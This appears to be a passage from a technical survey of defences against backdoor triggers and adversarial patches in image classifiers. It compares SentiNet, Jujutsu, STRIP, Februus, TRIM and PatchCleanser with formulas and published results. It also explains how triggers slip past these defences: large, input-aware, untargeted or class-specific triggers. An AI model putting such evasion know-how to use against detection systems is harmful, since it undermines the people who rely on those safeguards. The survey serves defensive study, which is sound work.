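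Several triggers at once can also cause difficulties, though Grad-CAM can usually separate two. When Chou and colleagues put two adversarial patches in the same picture in 2018, the map showed two separate bright areas. In 97.4% of cases, the masks met their criterion for success, which was to be disjoint and cover a substantial part of each patch. Jujutsu's box surrounds a single peak, so it will usually miss a second patch. Chen and colleagues designed it for one patch, but in 2023 they also tried removing each suspect region and searching again until the remaining one no longer changed the answer on other images. They report that this version performed well against two and three patches.

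A more basic problem is that both defences produce a suspect region for every image, including clean ones, because SentiNet's threshold is a percentage of the map's own maximum and Jujutsu always draws its box around the highest point. The later test on other images has to rule out the harmless regions. Chen and colleagues note that the box may contain the whole object, such as a small bird, in photographs of objects, but usually contains only a fragment in portraits and scenes.

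The more dangerous error happens when an attack is present but a harmless object has the higher peak. Chen and colleagues show an example where, without the average filter, the box covers part of the original scene and misses the patch. Pasting that region onto other images would reveal nothing unusual, so the attack would go undetected.

### Scoring saliency maps on known triggers

Researchers normally have no correct answer to compare a saliency map against. A planted trigger provides one, because they know which pixels changed the prediction. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) used planted triggers to score seven saliency methods on 36 backdoored networks, varying the triggers' size, position, colour, shape and texture.

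Lin and colleagues drew a box around the area that each method highlighted and scored it in two main ways. The overlap score, or intersection over union, is the area shared by the box and the true trigger, divided by the total area they cover. To measure the recovery rate, they restored the original pixels inside the box and counted how often the network then gave the right answer.

The two scores can differ a great deal. If the trigger is a 40 × 40 square, an 80 × 80 box that contains the whole trigger has an overlap score of 1,600/6,400, or 0.25. A 20 × 20 box inside the trigger also has a score of 0.25 (400/1,600). Restoring the pixels in the large box removes the attack completely, while restoring those in the small box leaves three quarters of the trigger in place.

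The table gives results for five of the methods on images with a grey 40-pixel square in the bottom right corner. Each entry shows the overlap score followed by the recovery rate. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a sharper map of pixel gradients. LIME hides different parts of the image, records the network's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, so it needs no access to the network's weights.

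| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel gradients | 0.32 / 45% | 0.20 / 79% | 0.47 / 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 / 13% | 0.59 / 100% | 0.40 / 63% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.37 / 45% | 0.80 / 98% | 0.45 / 64% |
| Occlusion | 0.39 / 34% | 0.24 / 34% | 0.39 / 62% |
| LIME | 0.49 / 75% | 0.39 / 68% | 0.52 / 86% |

Grad-CAM's performance depended heavily on the network. On ResNet50, the highlighted area generally covered the entire trigger, often with a wide margin. On VGG16 and AlexNet, it was often a small spot inside the trigger, and restoring that spot didn't correct the prediction. Plain gradients on VGG16 traced the edges of large triggers but missed the middle.

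Lin and colleagues concluded that only LIME could uncover a whole trigger. It had the best recovery rate on 14 of the 18 networks with several target classes, but on only eight of the 18 with a single target. It also did worse on large triggers. On VGG16, its recovery rate fell from 98% for a 20-pixel square in the corner to 60% for a 60-pixel one. Occlusion was sensitive to position because its window moves in fixed steps. Its overlap score for the 60-pixel square on VGG16 was 0.54 in the corner but 0.10 at a random position.

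These results seem hard to reconcile with SentiNet's success in 2018, since two of the three networks in its tests were VGG-16 models and it used Grad-CAM on both. SentiNet's low threshold may explain the difference, because it keeps fairly weak parts of the map, whereas Lin and colleagues boxed only the edges that an edge-detection algorithm found in the map. Detecting an attack may also require capturing less of the trigger than undoing the attack does. In one of the 2020 examples, the detected box matched the trigger almost perfectly, but the few trigger pixels outside it were still enough to produce the wrong answer. If a fragment can have that much influence, a defender who captures only part of a trigger may still see that part change the answer on other images.

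Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, criticised the 2020 approach on two grounds. It can't guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change in prediction, and comparing regions is too crude to register small differences between maps. Their own benchmark takes the highest-scoring pixels one by one, without drawing a box. It measures trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are among them. It then restores those pixels from the clean image and measures how much of the trigger's effect on the target class remains:

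remaining effect = (score after restoring − clean score) / (score with trigger − clean score)

If the target's score is 1 on the clean image, 9 with the trigger and 3 after restoring, the remaining effect is (3 − 1)/(9 − 1), or a quarter. Yang and colleagues also measure how much the true class's score recovers. Without that check, a method could do well by picking pixels whose replacement lowers the target's score, even if the network still doesn't recognise the object.

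They also found in 2024 that a seemingly minor choice, whether to keep or ignore the gradients' minus signs, can change which areas a map highlights, especially in small images. Researchers differ on this choice. For example, making one pixel of a black trigger brighter may weaken the trigger and so lower the target's score, which gives that pixel a negative gradient. A defender who looks for the highest value would then miss the trigger unless they ignored the signs.

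Both benchmarks can help a defender choose a saliency method in advance, but they need a clean copy of each image, so they can't show whether the map for a new image is right.

### Segmenting the trigger

Some recent work treats finding the trigger as a segmentation problem, aiming to outline the trigger itself instead of marking a box or a few coarse cells. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, cite a 2026 framework by Xue, Qian and Xu called Backdoor Trigger Segmentation, which aims to locate many kinds of trigger. Their defence, TRIM, divides the image with a general-purpose segmentation model, then replaces one region at a time and checks whether the prediction changes.

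In one example, a yellow square made a network label a picture of a cassette player "tench", a kind of fish. Removing the player's door, a computer mouse or a sheet of paper made no difference, but removing the yellow square changed the label to "cassette player". This method is a form of occlusion that covers areas along the outlines of things in the picture, so it should be less likely to miss a trigger that falls between two positions of a fixed window. It also works without gradients, so the defender doesn't need the network's weights.

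Segmentation has also become faster. Selective search took 2 seconds per image in Chou and colleagues' 2018 tests. In 2026, on newer hardware, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 0.53 seconds for a large segmentation model and 0.02 seconds for a small one.

Removing one region at a time is less reliable when an image contains several triggers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that if one trigger dominates, removing a weaker one may not change the prediction, so the weaker one goes unnoticed. The method could also miss both. Suppose the true class leads the target class by 5 points in a clean image, and two triggers add 12 and 7 points to the target's score. The target still leads by 7 points without the weaker trigger and by 2 points without the stronger one, so neither removal changes the prediction. A gradient-based map might show both triggers, because each raises the target's score.

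## Testing whether that part takes over other images

Once defenders have a suspect region, they can run the transplantation test, in which they paste the region onto unrelated clean images and check whether the network gives them the same label as the suspect image. A universal trigger should have this effect on most of the images, and a small ordinary object on only a few.

### How SentiNet runs the test

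SentiNet starts with a suspect image x′, the network's answer y and a mask m marking one candidate region. It pastes the region onto n clean held-out images z₁ to zₙ, in the position it came from, and counts how many of them now receive the answer y:

F = number of images zᵢ for which the network answers y on (1 − m) · zᵢ + m · x′

In 2018 Chou and colleagues used 100 held-out images, so F ran from 0 to 100.

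This count is misleading when the region is large. A bus that fills two thirds of a photograph will hide most of whatever was in the held-out picture, and the network will often answer "bus" although nobody has attacked anything. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with an inert pattern s, such as random noise, in place of the region's contents. This time it records the network's average confidence:

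C = average over the images zᵢ of the highest class probability on (1 − m) · zᵢ + m · s

If C stays high, the network can still recognise something in the rest of the picture, so a region of that shape doesn't hide much. If C falls, the answers may have changed just because the region hides the object. An attack should have both a high F and a high C.

F compares the new answer with y, and C is the network's confidence in whatever answer it gives, so neither number depends on the true labels of the held-out images.

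No pattern is inert for every network, so the defender has to check that the chosen pattern has little effect on the model being tested. Chou and colleagues tried random noise and a checkerboard on the altered face-recognition network and got almost the same results with both.

The defender still has to decide how high these measures must be to indicate an attack. SentiNet sets that boundary using clean images only. Chou and colleagues rejected fixed thresholds because they saw no good way to set them or to weigh one measure against the other. They also rejected training a classifier on known attacks, since a defender won't have examples of the next one. SentiNet runs the test on clean images and plots each result as a point, with F and C as its coordinates. It divides one axis into intervals, takes the most extreme clean point in each, and fits a curve to those points. A few clean points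 will still lie beyond the curve, and SentiNet uses their distances from it to set a margin. It treats a new image as an attack if its point lies beyond the curve by more than the margin.

### A trigger, a mug and a bus

In an invented example, the curve fitted to clean images is the line C = 0.95 − 0.006F, and the margin is 0.02. The defender tests regions from three suspect images on 100 held-out images.

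| Suspect region | Share of the image | F | C | Line at that F | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker that produces "toaster" | 6% | 96 | 0.90 | 0.37 | attack |
| Coffee mug | 6% | 3 | 0.90 | 0.93 | clean |
| Bus | 65% | 85 | 0.35 | 0.44 | clean |

The sticker and the mug cover equally small areas, so they have the same C, and only the count distinguishes them. The sticker and the bus both take over most of the held-out pictures, but the inert pattern distinguishes them, because a block of noise the size of the bus also lowers the network's confidence.

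An attacker's sticker as large as the bus would score much like the bus and pass as clean. Chou and colleagues found this limit in 2018 when they enlarged adversarial patches and made them more transparent. A patch covering more than about 35% of the image could fall on the clean side of the curve while still fooling the network about 90% of the time.

### What SentiNet caught

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet in 2018 on the altered face network, the poisoned traffic-sign network and an ordinary ImageNet network attacked with the toaster patch. For the patch, they used both pasted digital copies and the video of a printed copy beside a banana.

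| Attack | Attacked images that fooled the network | Of these, caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp on faces | 368 of 400 | 365 (99.2%) | 1 of 400 (0.3%) |
| Flower on stop signs | 134 of 145 | 114 (85%) | 19 of 145 (13.1%) |
| Digital toaster patch | 338 of 400 | 333 (98.5%) | 4.8% |
| Printed toaster patch, video frames | 541 of 541 | 93.7% | 9.8% of 610 |

(The paper's text calls the flagged clean faces and signs false negatives. Its table lists them correctly as false positives.)

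The detection rates leave out attacked images that failed to fool the network. That is reasonable for measuring protection, but failed attempts would also be worth knowing about. Chou and colleagues suggest that SentiNet could look for them by running the same test on the class the network ranks second.

More successful attacks were generally easier to detect, as the assumption about salient features predicts. Two toaster patches in the same picture fooled the network 369 times out of 400, compared with 338 times with one patch. SentiNet detected more than 99% of those attacks.

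The test was weakest on traffic signs. Chou and colleagues blame the coarse saliency maps, but the held-out images may have contributed too. They were drawn with equal probability from the network's three classes, so about a third would already have been classified as the suspect class. Even a harmless region that changed no answers would then get an F of about 33. The trigger was also harder to distinguish from harmless regions because the attackers had trained it to work only on stop signs. A defender can avoid the first problem by excluding held-out images that already belong to the suspect class.

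Later work has not overturned the basic result for small stickers. *CUBA* (2025), which presents a new backdoor attack, still describes localised patterns as usually detectable by SentiNet. How well SentiNet works is less certain, as a 2023 comparison with Jujutsu suggests.

### Pasting where it matters least

Jujutsu (Chen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the occlusion problem by pasting the suspect box at the lowest point of each held-out image's smoothed saliency map. The held-out image's own object usually lies elsewhere and stays visible, so Jujutsu needs neither an inert pattern nor a fitted curve. It pastes the box onto two held-out images, drawn at random from 1,000, and flags the suspect image only if the model gives both the same answer as it gave the suspect image.

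In one example, Chen and colleagues pasted a harmless box from a picture of a sloth bear at a random position in a held-out image. The box covered the main object, and the network classified the image as "sloth bear". When they pasted it into the least salient area instead, the classification did not change to "sloth bear". Across ImageNet, using the least salient area cut false positives from 2.9% to 1.55%, while detection fell only from 99.1% to 98.4%.

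Choosing the number of held-out images involves a similar trade-off. With one image, the whole defence caught 98.8% of attacks and flagged 4.8% of clean pictures. With three, it caught 96.4% and flagged 0.8%. With each extra image, a harmless region is more likely to fail the test, but so is a real patch.

The table shows Jujutsu's detection rates in 2023 for patches covering 5%, 6% and 7% of the image.

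| Images | 5% patch | 6% patch | 7% patch | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 93.4% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 3.8–4.2% |
| ImageNette | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 8.1–9.2% |
| CelebA | 69.1% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Places365 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 0.5–0.6% |

The one poor result, for small patches on faces, follows from the rule that both held-out images must change. That patch caused the network to misclassify 83.2% of faces. If it worked at the same rate on held-out faces, and independently on each, it would take over both 0.832 × 0.832 = 69.2% of the time, almost exactly the detection rate. The same calculation for the smallest ImageNet patch gives 88.5%, somewhat below the 93.4% that Chen and colleagues measured, so independence is only a rough approximation. A patch that often fails on new images will also often go undetected.

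The false positives come mostly from objects that fit inside the box, such as a chihuahua that Jujutsu pasted into a picture of a dowitcher, a wading bird. The network classified the result as "chihuahua", which is reasonable because the picture now contains one. Jujutsu therefore uses its repair stage as a second check and cancels the alarm if the label stays the same after repair.

Chen and colleagues also ran SentiNet on ImageNet, with 100 held-out images as in the original and patches of 5% to 7%. SentiNet caught 73.0% of attacks and flagged 7.7% of clean images, while Jujutsu caught 96.9% and flagged 1.7%. Jujutsu's 1.7% includes its second check, which SentiNet does not have. On detection alone, Jujutsu flagged about 4%, so much of its advantage in false positives comes from that check.

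Chen and colleagues' results also call for caution because they were testing a rival to their own method. They used a different network from the 2018 tests, and their patches covered at most 7% of the image, compared with about 25% for the digital patch in 2018. They also attribute SentiNet's false positives to its pasting regions at random places, but the published algorithm appears to keep each region where it was. The gap in detection is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but neither 98.5% nor 73.0% is a general figure for SentiNet.

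Jujutsu's own results held up in further tests in 2023. On six more ImageNet networks, it caught more than 98% of attacks on average and flagged 2.2% of clean images. With one setting, it caught 95.9% of the successful attacks in the video of a printed patch beside a phone and flagged 3.0% of clean frames.

All of these attacks were adversarial patches, computed to work anywhere in a picture. A planted trigger that works in only one position could evade Jujutsu, which moves the suspect region, but not SentiNet, which keeps it in place.

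### Blending whole images

A defender can test whether a trigger persists across images without finding it first. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed blending the entire suspect image with randomly chosen held-out images and feeding the blends to the network. If the suspect image is a clean photograph of a dog, each blend is a confusing mixture of a dog and something else. A universal trigger in the suspect image should still produce the target class in nearly every blend.

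STRIP measures this with Shannon entropy, which is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads it over several. For the nth blend it is

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the probability of class i. STRIP averages Hₙ over all N blends and raises the alarm if the average is too low. A blend that the network labels "airplane" with 99% probability and "dog" with 1% has an entropy of about 0.08. An even split between "dog" and "ship" has an entropy of 1.

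The formula measures the average entropy of the network's predictions, which differs slightly from Gao and colleagues' description of the method as looking for predictions that stay constant. If the network classified one blend as a dog and the next as a ship, both with high confidence, both entropies would be close to zero, and so would their average. The method works because blending normally lowers a network's confidence, so it should work less well on networks whose confidence is always high or always low.

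The defender sets the threshold using only clean images, by measuring their entropies, assuming they are normally distributed and choosing an acceptable false positive rate. In one 2019 experiment on CIFAR-10, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, or 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. Gao and colleagues give 0.28 because of rounding.

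In 2019 Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each of five combinations of trigger and dataset. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed no triggered images in four of the combinations. In the fifth, a small square on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85%. STRIP also worked when the trigger was a faint picture of Hello Kitty spread over the whole image, where SentiNet would have no small region to cut out. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP is ineffective against triggers that work only on certain source classes.

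Other researchers have since confirmed the result for planted patches. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (Do, Harikumar and colleagues, 2022) found STRIP effective even when a network had several such triggers. At a 10% false positive rate, however, STRIP missed more than 90% of attacks that used a different trigger for each image or slightly warped the whole picture. *IDEA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents that operate software by looking at the screen. STRIP caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger, at a false positive rate of 1.1%, but at most 16.9% of steps with any other kind of trigger.

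When Chen and colleagues ran STRIP on ImageNet in 2023, it caught only about 6% of adversarial patches, because blending them with another picture faded them and they stopped working. A network with a backdoor, unlike an ordinary one, has been trained to respond to its trigger and may do so even when the trigger is faint. In 2019, Gao and colleagues trained a network with a trigger that was 90% transparent, and it still worked on 99.9% of images. STRIP therefore covers planted triggers but not patches, while the transplantation test covers both because it pastes them at full strength.

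Two recent papers found further limits to STRIP. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested it on networks trained to perform well on every subgroup of their data, and found no threshold that separated triggered images from clean ones. The paper attributed this to the training, which it said makes a network less confident in general, so the entropy is high for all images. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted STRIP to segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, by averaging the entropy over the pixels. It concluded that STRIP is ineffective on these networks.

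SentiNet, Jujutsu and STRIP also assume the attacker wants one particular answer. The backdoor in *CUBA* is untargeted, and its triggered images have high entropy under STRIP. In 2023, Chen and colleagues tried to adapt Jujutsu to untargeted patches by dropping the comparison on held-out images, but this version flagged 44% of clean images.

### When attacks are rare

SentiNet detected 98.5% of attacks that used the digital patch, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. How useful that is depends on how common attacks are. If a system processed a million images and 100 of them contained a patch that would fool it, SentiNet would, at these rates, catch all but one or two of the attacks but also flag about 48,000 clean images.

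- Of the 100 attacked images, SentiNet would catch 98.5% × 100, or about 98.
- Of the 999,900 clean images, it would flag 4.8% × 999,900, or about 48,000.

Only about one alarm in 490 would be real. In general, if r is the share of images under attack, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

When attacks are rare, the false positive rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. Raising d to 100% would add one or two true alarms to the 98 and remove none of the 48,000 false ones. With Jujutsu's ImageNet figures (d = 96.9%, f = 1.7%), about one alarm in 180 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to be about 0.01%, or one clean image in 10,000.

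The published experiments are too small to establish a false-alarm rate that low. Even if SentiNet had flagged none of the 400 clean faces, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence, or 7,500 false alarms per million images. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms.

A defender can combine the results from several frames of a video. Chou and colleagues took a majority vote over every ten frames of their 2018 banana videos, and the vote gave the right answer throughout the clean video and rejected the attacked one. If errors in different frames were independent, a false positive rate of 9.8% per frame would produce a wrong majority in about one clean group in 7,600. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a harmless region that looks suspicious in one will often look suspicious in the next,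 and two short videos of one banana are too little data to measure how often this happens.

How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what the system does next. Reviewing 48,000 images by hand to find 98 attacks would be impractical. A face-recognition gate could have people step forward again, but a car that reads road signs can't skip one in twenty. Some defences repair a suspicious image and classify it again instead of rejecting it, so a false alarm does little harm if the repaired image is still classified correctly.

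### Running time

The defences also differ greatly in speed. The table gives the extra time per image.

| Defence | Extra time per image | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | 2.5 seconds | Chou and colleagues |
| SentiNet | about 23.3 seconds | Doan and colleagues |
| Jujutsu | 0.346 seconds | Chen and colleagues |
| STRIP, 10 blends | 0.006 seconds | Gao and colleagues |

The higher figure for SentiNet, 23.3 seconds, comes from *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019), which presents a competing defence that took at most 0.030 seconds. *Februus* does not explain how the SentiNet figure was obtained.

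The lower figure is partly an estimate. The 2018 test took close to 5 seconds, about 2.4 to find the region and 2.5 to run the network on the test images. Chou and colleagues attributed the second part to their software and replaced it with 0.1 seconds, the longest they expected an efficient version to need. They assumed that a large batch of images takes no longer than a single one, which seems optimistic because SentiNet has to classify 600 pictures for every suspect image (three candidate masks, 100 held-out images and two versions of each).

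Jujutsu classifies only two extra pictures, and the defender can find their least salient areas in advance. In 2023, computing the saliency map took 340 of its 346 milliseconds, even with 15 noisy copies instead of the usual 50. Chen and colleagues estimate that a faster saliency method would cut the total to about 6 milliseconds, roughly the time their network needs to classify one image.

STRIP needs no saliency map. With it, Gao and colleagues found in 2019 that ten blends per image were enough to separate clean from triggered traffic signs completely. Their images were 32 pixels wide and their network was small, so the test would take longer on the larger images that SentiNet and Jujutsu handled.

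Doan and colleagues put the acceptable delay for self-driving cars at around 100 milliseconds. STRIP is well within that limit, and Jujutsu would be if the estimate for the faster version is right. Chou and colleagues consider SentiNet fast enough for face recognition but concede it could be impractical for driving.

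## Removing the trigger and restoring the image

Some systems can't discard an image when a detector flags it as suspicious. A car approaching a road sign, for example, has to act on some reading of the sign. Doan and colleagues designed their defence, Februus, for such cases. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) point out in *PatchCleanser* that an attacker who can set off a detector at will can also make the system refuse to answer every time, which is a serious problem if no human driver can take over.

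The simplest repair is to cover the suspect region with a blank box. This stops the trigger from working, but the box often hides more of the scene than the trigger did. In one example from Chen and colleagues, an adversarial patch made a network label a picture "toaster". Blanking out the region changed the label to "monitor", which was also wrong. The network produced the correct label, "drumstick", only after they filled the region with generated content. Doan and colleagues found that blanking alone could reduce accuracy by as much as 10%. Their defence and several later ones therefore use inpainting, which fills the blank region with plausible content based on its surroundings.

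### Februus

Februus treats every image as if it might contain a trigger, so it has no detection step. It computes a Grad-CAM map for the network's prediction, rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, and replaces the part of the image where the map exceeds a threshold with a box of neutral colour. A second network fills in the box, and the original network, which still has its backdoor, classifies the result.

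A low threshold removes a large region, which is more likely to include the whole trigger but is harder to fill convincingly. In the earlier Grad-CAM example, the sticker's cell had a value of 2.0 and the dog's collar 0.8, or 1.0 and 0.4 after rescaling. A threshold of 0.5 would remove only the sticker, while one of 0.3 would remove the collar too. Doan and colleagues choose the threshold once for each task, using clean held-out images, so they don't need any examples of attacks. They remove as much as they can while keeping the loss of accuracy below 2%.

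The network that fills the hole is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. During training, a generator receives clean photographs with grey boxes of random sizes in random places and tries to fill them in. Two other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell real pictures from filled ones. One looks at the whole picture and the other only at the filled region. The generator's loss is

L = E[ ‖M · (G(x, M) − x)‖ ] − γ ( E[D_global] + E[D_local] )

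Here x is the original photograph, M is 1 inside the hole and 0 elsewhere, and G(x, M) is the filled picture. The first term is small when the new pixels are close to the original ones. D_global and D_local are the discriminators' scores for how real the picture looks, and γ sets their weight. The first term alone would tend to produce a blurred average of everything that might have been in the hole, and the discriminators penalise blur. Training the GAN requires no labels, so the defender can use any suitable collection of photographs. Choosing the threshold requires some labelled images because it depends on accuracy.

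Doan and colleagues tested Februus in 2020 on networks with planted triggers such as a flower and a Post-it note.

| Images | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy on clean images, before → after | Accuracy on repaired attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% → 0.25% | 90.8% → 90.2% | 90.1% |
| German traffic signs | 100% → 0.00% | 96.8% → 95.1% | 96.6% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100% → 0.12% | 97.0% → 95.6% | 97.0% |
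| Faces (VGGFace2) | 100% → 0.00% | 91.9% → 91.8% | 91.8% |

On both sets of traffic signs, the network did about 1.5 points better on repaired attack images than on clean images put through the same process. This is probably because Februus always removes the most influential region, which is the sticker on an attacked sign but is likely to be the identifying symbol on a clean one.

Large triggers make an image harder to restore because they leave less of it to work from. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, Februus still cut the attack's success rate to 1.93%, but the network classified only 80.6% of the repaired signs correctly. Accuracy began to fall once the trigger covered more than 14% of the image. A trigger in two separate pieces was much easier to handle. On faces, it succeeded 0.32% of the time after repair, and accuracy remained at 91.4%.

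Februus added between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image in these tests, well within the 100-millisecond limit for self-driving cars. It is fast because it computes one saliency map and fills one hole, without running the network on a set of held-out images.

In 2025 Abbasi and colleagues still described Februus as effective against many patch-style triggers. But it misses patches whose influence falls below its fixed threshold, which is why it restored the right answer only 0.2% of the time when Chen and colleagues tested it in 2023 on faces with adversarial patches.

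### How much of the region to replace

Jujutsu repairs only the images that its transplantation test has flagged. It blanks out a set fraction of the pixels in the suspect box, selected at random, and a GAN called PICNet fills them in. If the network's prediction then changes, Jujutsu returns the new prediction. Otherwise, it removes the flag.

Chen and colleagues found that blanking 75% of the suspect pixels was enough to change the attacker's answer in over 99.9% of attacks. Leaving the rest in place helps when the alarm is false. When Jujutsu replaced 25% or 50% of the box in the wrongly flagged chihuahua picture, the network still recognised the dog and Jujutsu cancelled the alarm. When it replaced 75% or more, the dog was no longer recognisable and the false alarm remained.

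The table shows averages over the four datasets in the 2023 tests, with patches covering 5% to 7% of the image.

| Share of the box replaced | Right answers, with inpainting | Right answers, blanking only | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28.6% | 49.5% | 37.9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 91.8% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 73.8% | 71.2% | 95.8% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 79.7% | 73.2% | 95.9% | 0.7% |

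Inpainting does worse than blanking when only a quarter of the box is replaced. The GAN works from the surrounding pixels, most of which still belong to the patch, so it tends to rebuild the patch. When the whole box is replaced, inpainting is 6.6 points better than blanking on average. The gain is largest on celebrities' faces (64.6% against 48.1%), but faces also have the lowest score because the GAN has to reproduce one particular person's features.

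These scores can't be compared directly with ordinary accuracy, because Chen and colleagues count an attacked image only if the network classified the original correctly. The repaired scenes can therefore score 81.4% even though the scene classifier is right on only 54% of clean images.

Box size involves a similar trade-off. On ImageNet, with a box covering about 12% of the image, Jujutsu caught 91.9% of attacks and the network gave the right answer on 81.9% of attacked images. With a box of about 30%, these figures were 99.1% and 63.1%, and false alarms rose from 0.1% to 7.8%. The video of a printed patch beside a phone needed an unusually large box, and replacing half of it worked best, giving 95.3% right answers, compared with 81.9% for replacing all of it. With three patches in a picture, the extended version of Jujutsu caught 96.8% of attacks but restored the right answer in only 47.0%.

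### Repair using only the model's answers

Februus and Jujutsu both need gradients, so they don't work for a defender who can only send images to a model and see its predictions. TRIM, the 2026 defence by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, needs only those predictions. It segments the image, replaces one region at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. It skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, since these are probably the main object or the background. It then combines the regions whose replacement changed the prediction into one mask and inpaints the masked area of the original image once.

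TRIM also keeps a memory of regions it has already checked. A separate network turns each region into a list of numbers z, and TRIM compares two regions by computing

κ = exp(−γ ‖z₁ − z₂‖²)

The similarity score κ is 1 for identical regions and approaches 0 as regions become more different. If κ is above 0.9, TRIM reuses its earlier decision. After 1,000 images, only 10% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, still needed inpainting.

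On CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the average success rate of five kinds of attack from 97.9% to 3.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. Februus lost much less clean accuracy on the same dataset, though with different networks and triggers. On ImageNet-10, TRIM cut the average attack success rate from 78.5% to 5.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 81.6% to 76.8%. The 78.5% average is low because one of the five attacks hardly worked even before TRIM was applied. On German traffic signs, TRIM cut the success rate of a patch attack from 99.2% to 4.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.0% to 87.8%.

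One likely reason for these losses is that TRIM tests for concentration but not for persistence, so it can mistake a small object for a trigger if the right answer depends on that object. The size limit protects only large objects, and it would also exclude a trigger covering more than a quarter of the image.

Clean accuracy also depends heavily on how similar two regions must be for TRIM to count them as a match. In one test on ImageNet-10, it was 79.1% without TRIM, 73.1% with a similarity threshold of 0.95, and 24.9% with a threshold of 0.80. The lower threshold presumably let more harmless regions match a remembered trigger. TRIM is meant for defenders with no clean labelled images, who would have no direct way of noticing such a loss.

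TRIM was least effective against input-aware triggers, which differ from one image to the next. It reduced their success from 98.1% to 16.3%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that such patterns are harder to isolate and seldom match anything in the memory. When two triggers appeared together, success fell from 91.6% to 3.5%, even though TRIM can miss the weaker one. Once TRIM has identified the stronger trigger in one image, it can use its memory to recognise that trigger in later images and concentrate on the other regions.

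The running time depends mainly on the inpainting. For large photographs, TRIM uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which took 5.87 seconds per reconstruction. A simpler method that spreads neighbouring pixels into the hole took 0.02 seconds. ImageNet-10 pictures had about 51 regions each, so checking every region in turn would take about 2 seconds (51 × 0.04), even with the simpler method and a fast classifier that also takes 0.02 seconds. That is far too slow for a car unless the system checks many regions at once or reuses stored results for most of them.

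### Masking with a guarantee

All three defences depend on finding the trigger, and their results show only how well they worked against the attacks their designers tried. Certified defences instead prove that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer on certain images.

One early approach limits how much of the picture each of the network's features depends on, so a small patch can corrupt only a few of them. PatchGuard, from 2020, also masks the area that contributes the most evidence for a class, since a patch would have to contribute a lot to change the prediction. But limiting the features this way discards useful information. According to Xiang and colleagues, the best certified defences of this kind reached about 55% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures in 2021, when ordinary networks reached 80% to 90%. In 2023 Chen and colleagues reported 11.7% accuracy for PatchGuard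 under attack and 77.5% for Jujutsu, but only PatchGuard's figure is a provable minimum.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, works with any classifier. It doesn't look for the patch at all. It uses a fixed set of masks, arranged so that at least one of them will cover the patch completely wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

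m = p + s − 1

pixels wide. For example, suppose the patch is 5 pixels wide and the masks start at pixels 0, 5, 10 and so on. A patch starting at pixel 4 ends at pixel 8, so the first mask has to cover pixels 0 to 8, which makes it 9 pixels wide. A patch starting at pixel 5 falls under the second mask. On a 32-pixel image, six positions in each direction are enough, giving 36 masks.

PatchCleanser applies each mask to a separate copy of the image and classifies the copies. If they all get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority label and classifies it again with every mask added in turn as a second mask. If one of these copies keeps its label under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns that label. If none does, it returns the majority label.

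Suppose a stop sign carries a sticker that makes the network answer "speed limit". The network still gives that answer under 33 of the 36 masks. It answers "warning" under two masks that cover part of the sticker, and "stop" under the one that covers all of it. In the second round, the "warning" copies fail because their answer changes to "stop" when the second mask covers the whole sticker. The "stop" copy passes because the sticker is already hidden, so the answer remains "stop" wherever the second mask goes.

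The guarantee requires the network to classify the clean image x correctly under every pair of masks:

F(x · m₀ · m₁) = y for all masks m₀ and m₁ in the set

Here F is the network, y is the true label, and each mask is 0 inside its square and 1 elsewhere. The two masks may be the same, so the condition includes single masks. If it holds, PatchCleanser can't return a wrong answer when someone adds a patch:

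- The first-round answers can't all be wrong, because one mask hides the patch and gives the right answer.
- A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the right answer, which breaks the agreement.
- A wrong majority can't win, because the right answer is then in the minority, and the copy whose mask hides the patch passes the second round.

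The proof assumes a limit on the patch's size, but nothing about its content or how salient it is. The defender has to estimate that limit in advance, and larger masks make the condition harder to meet.

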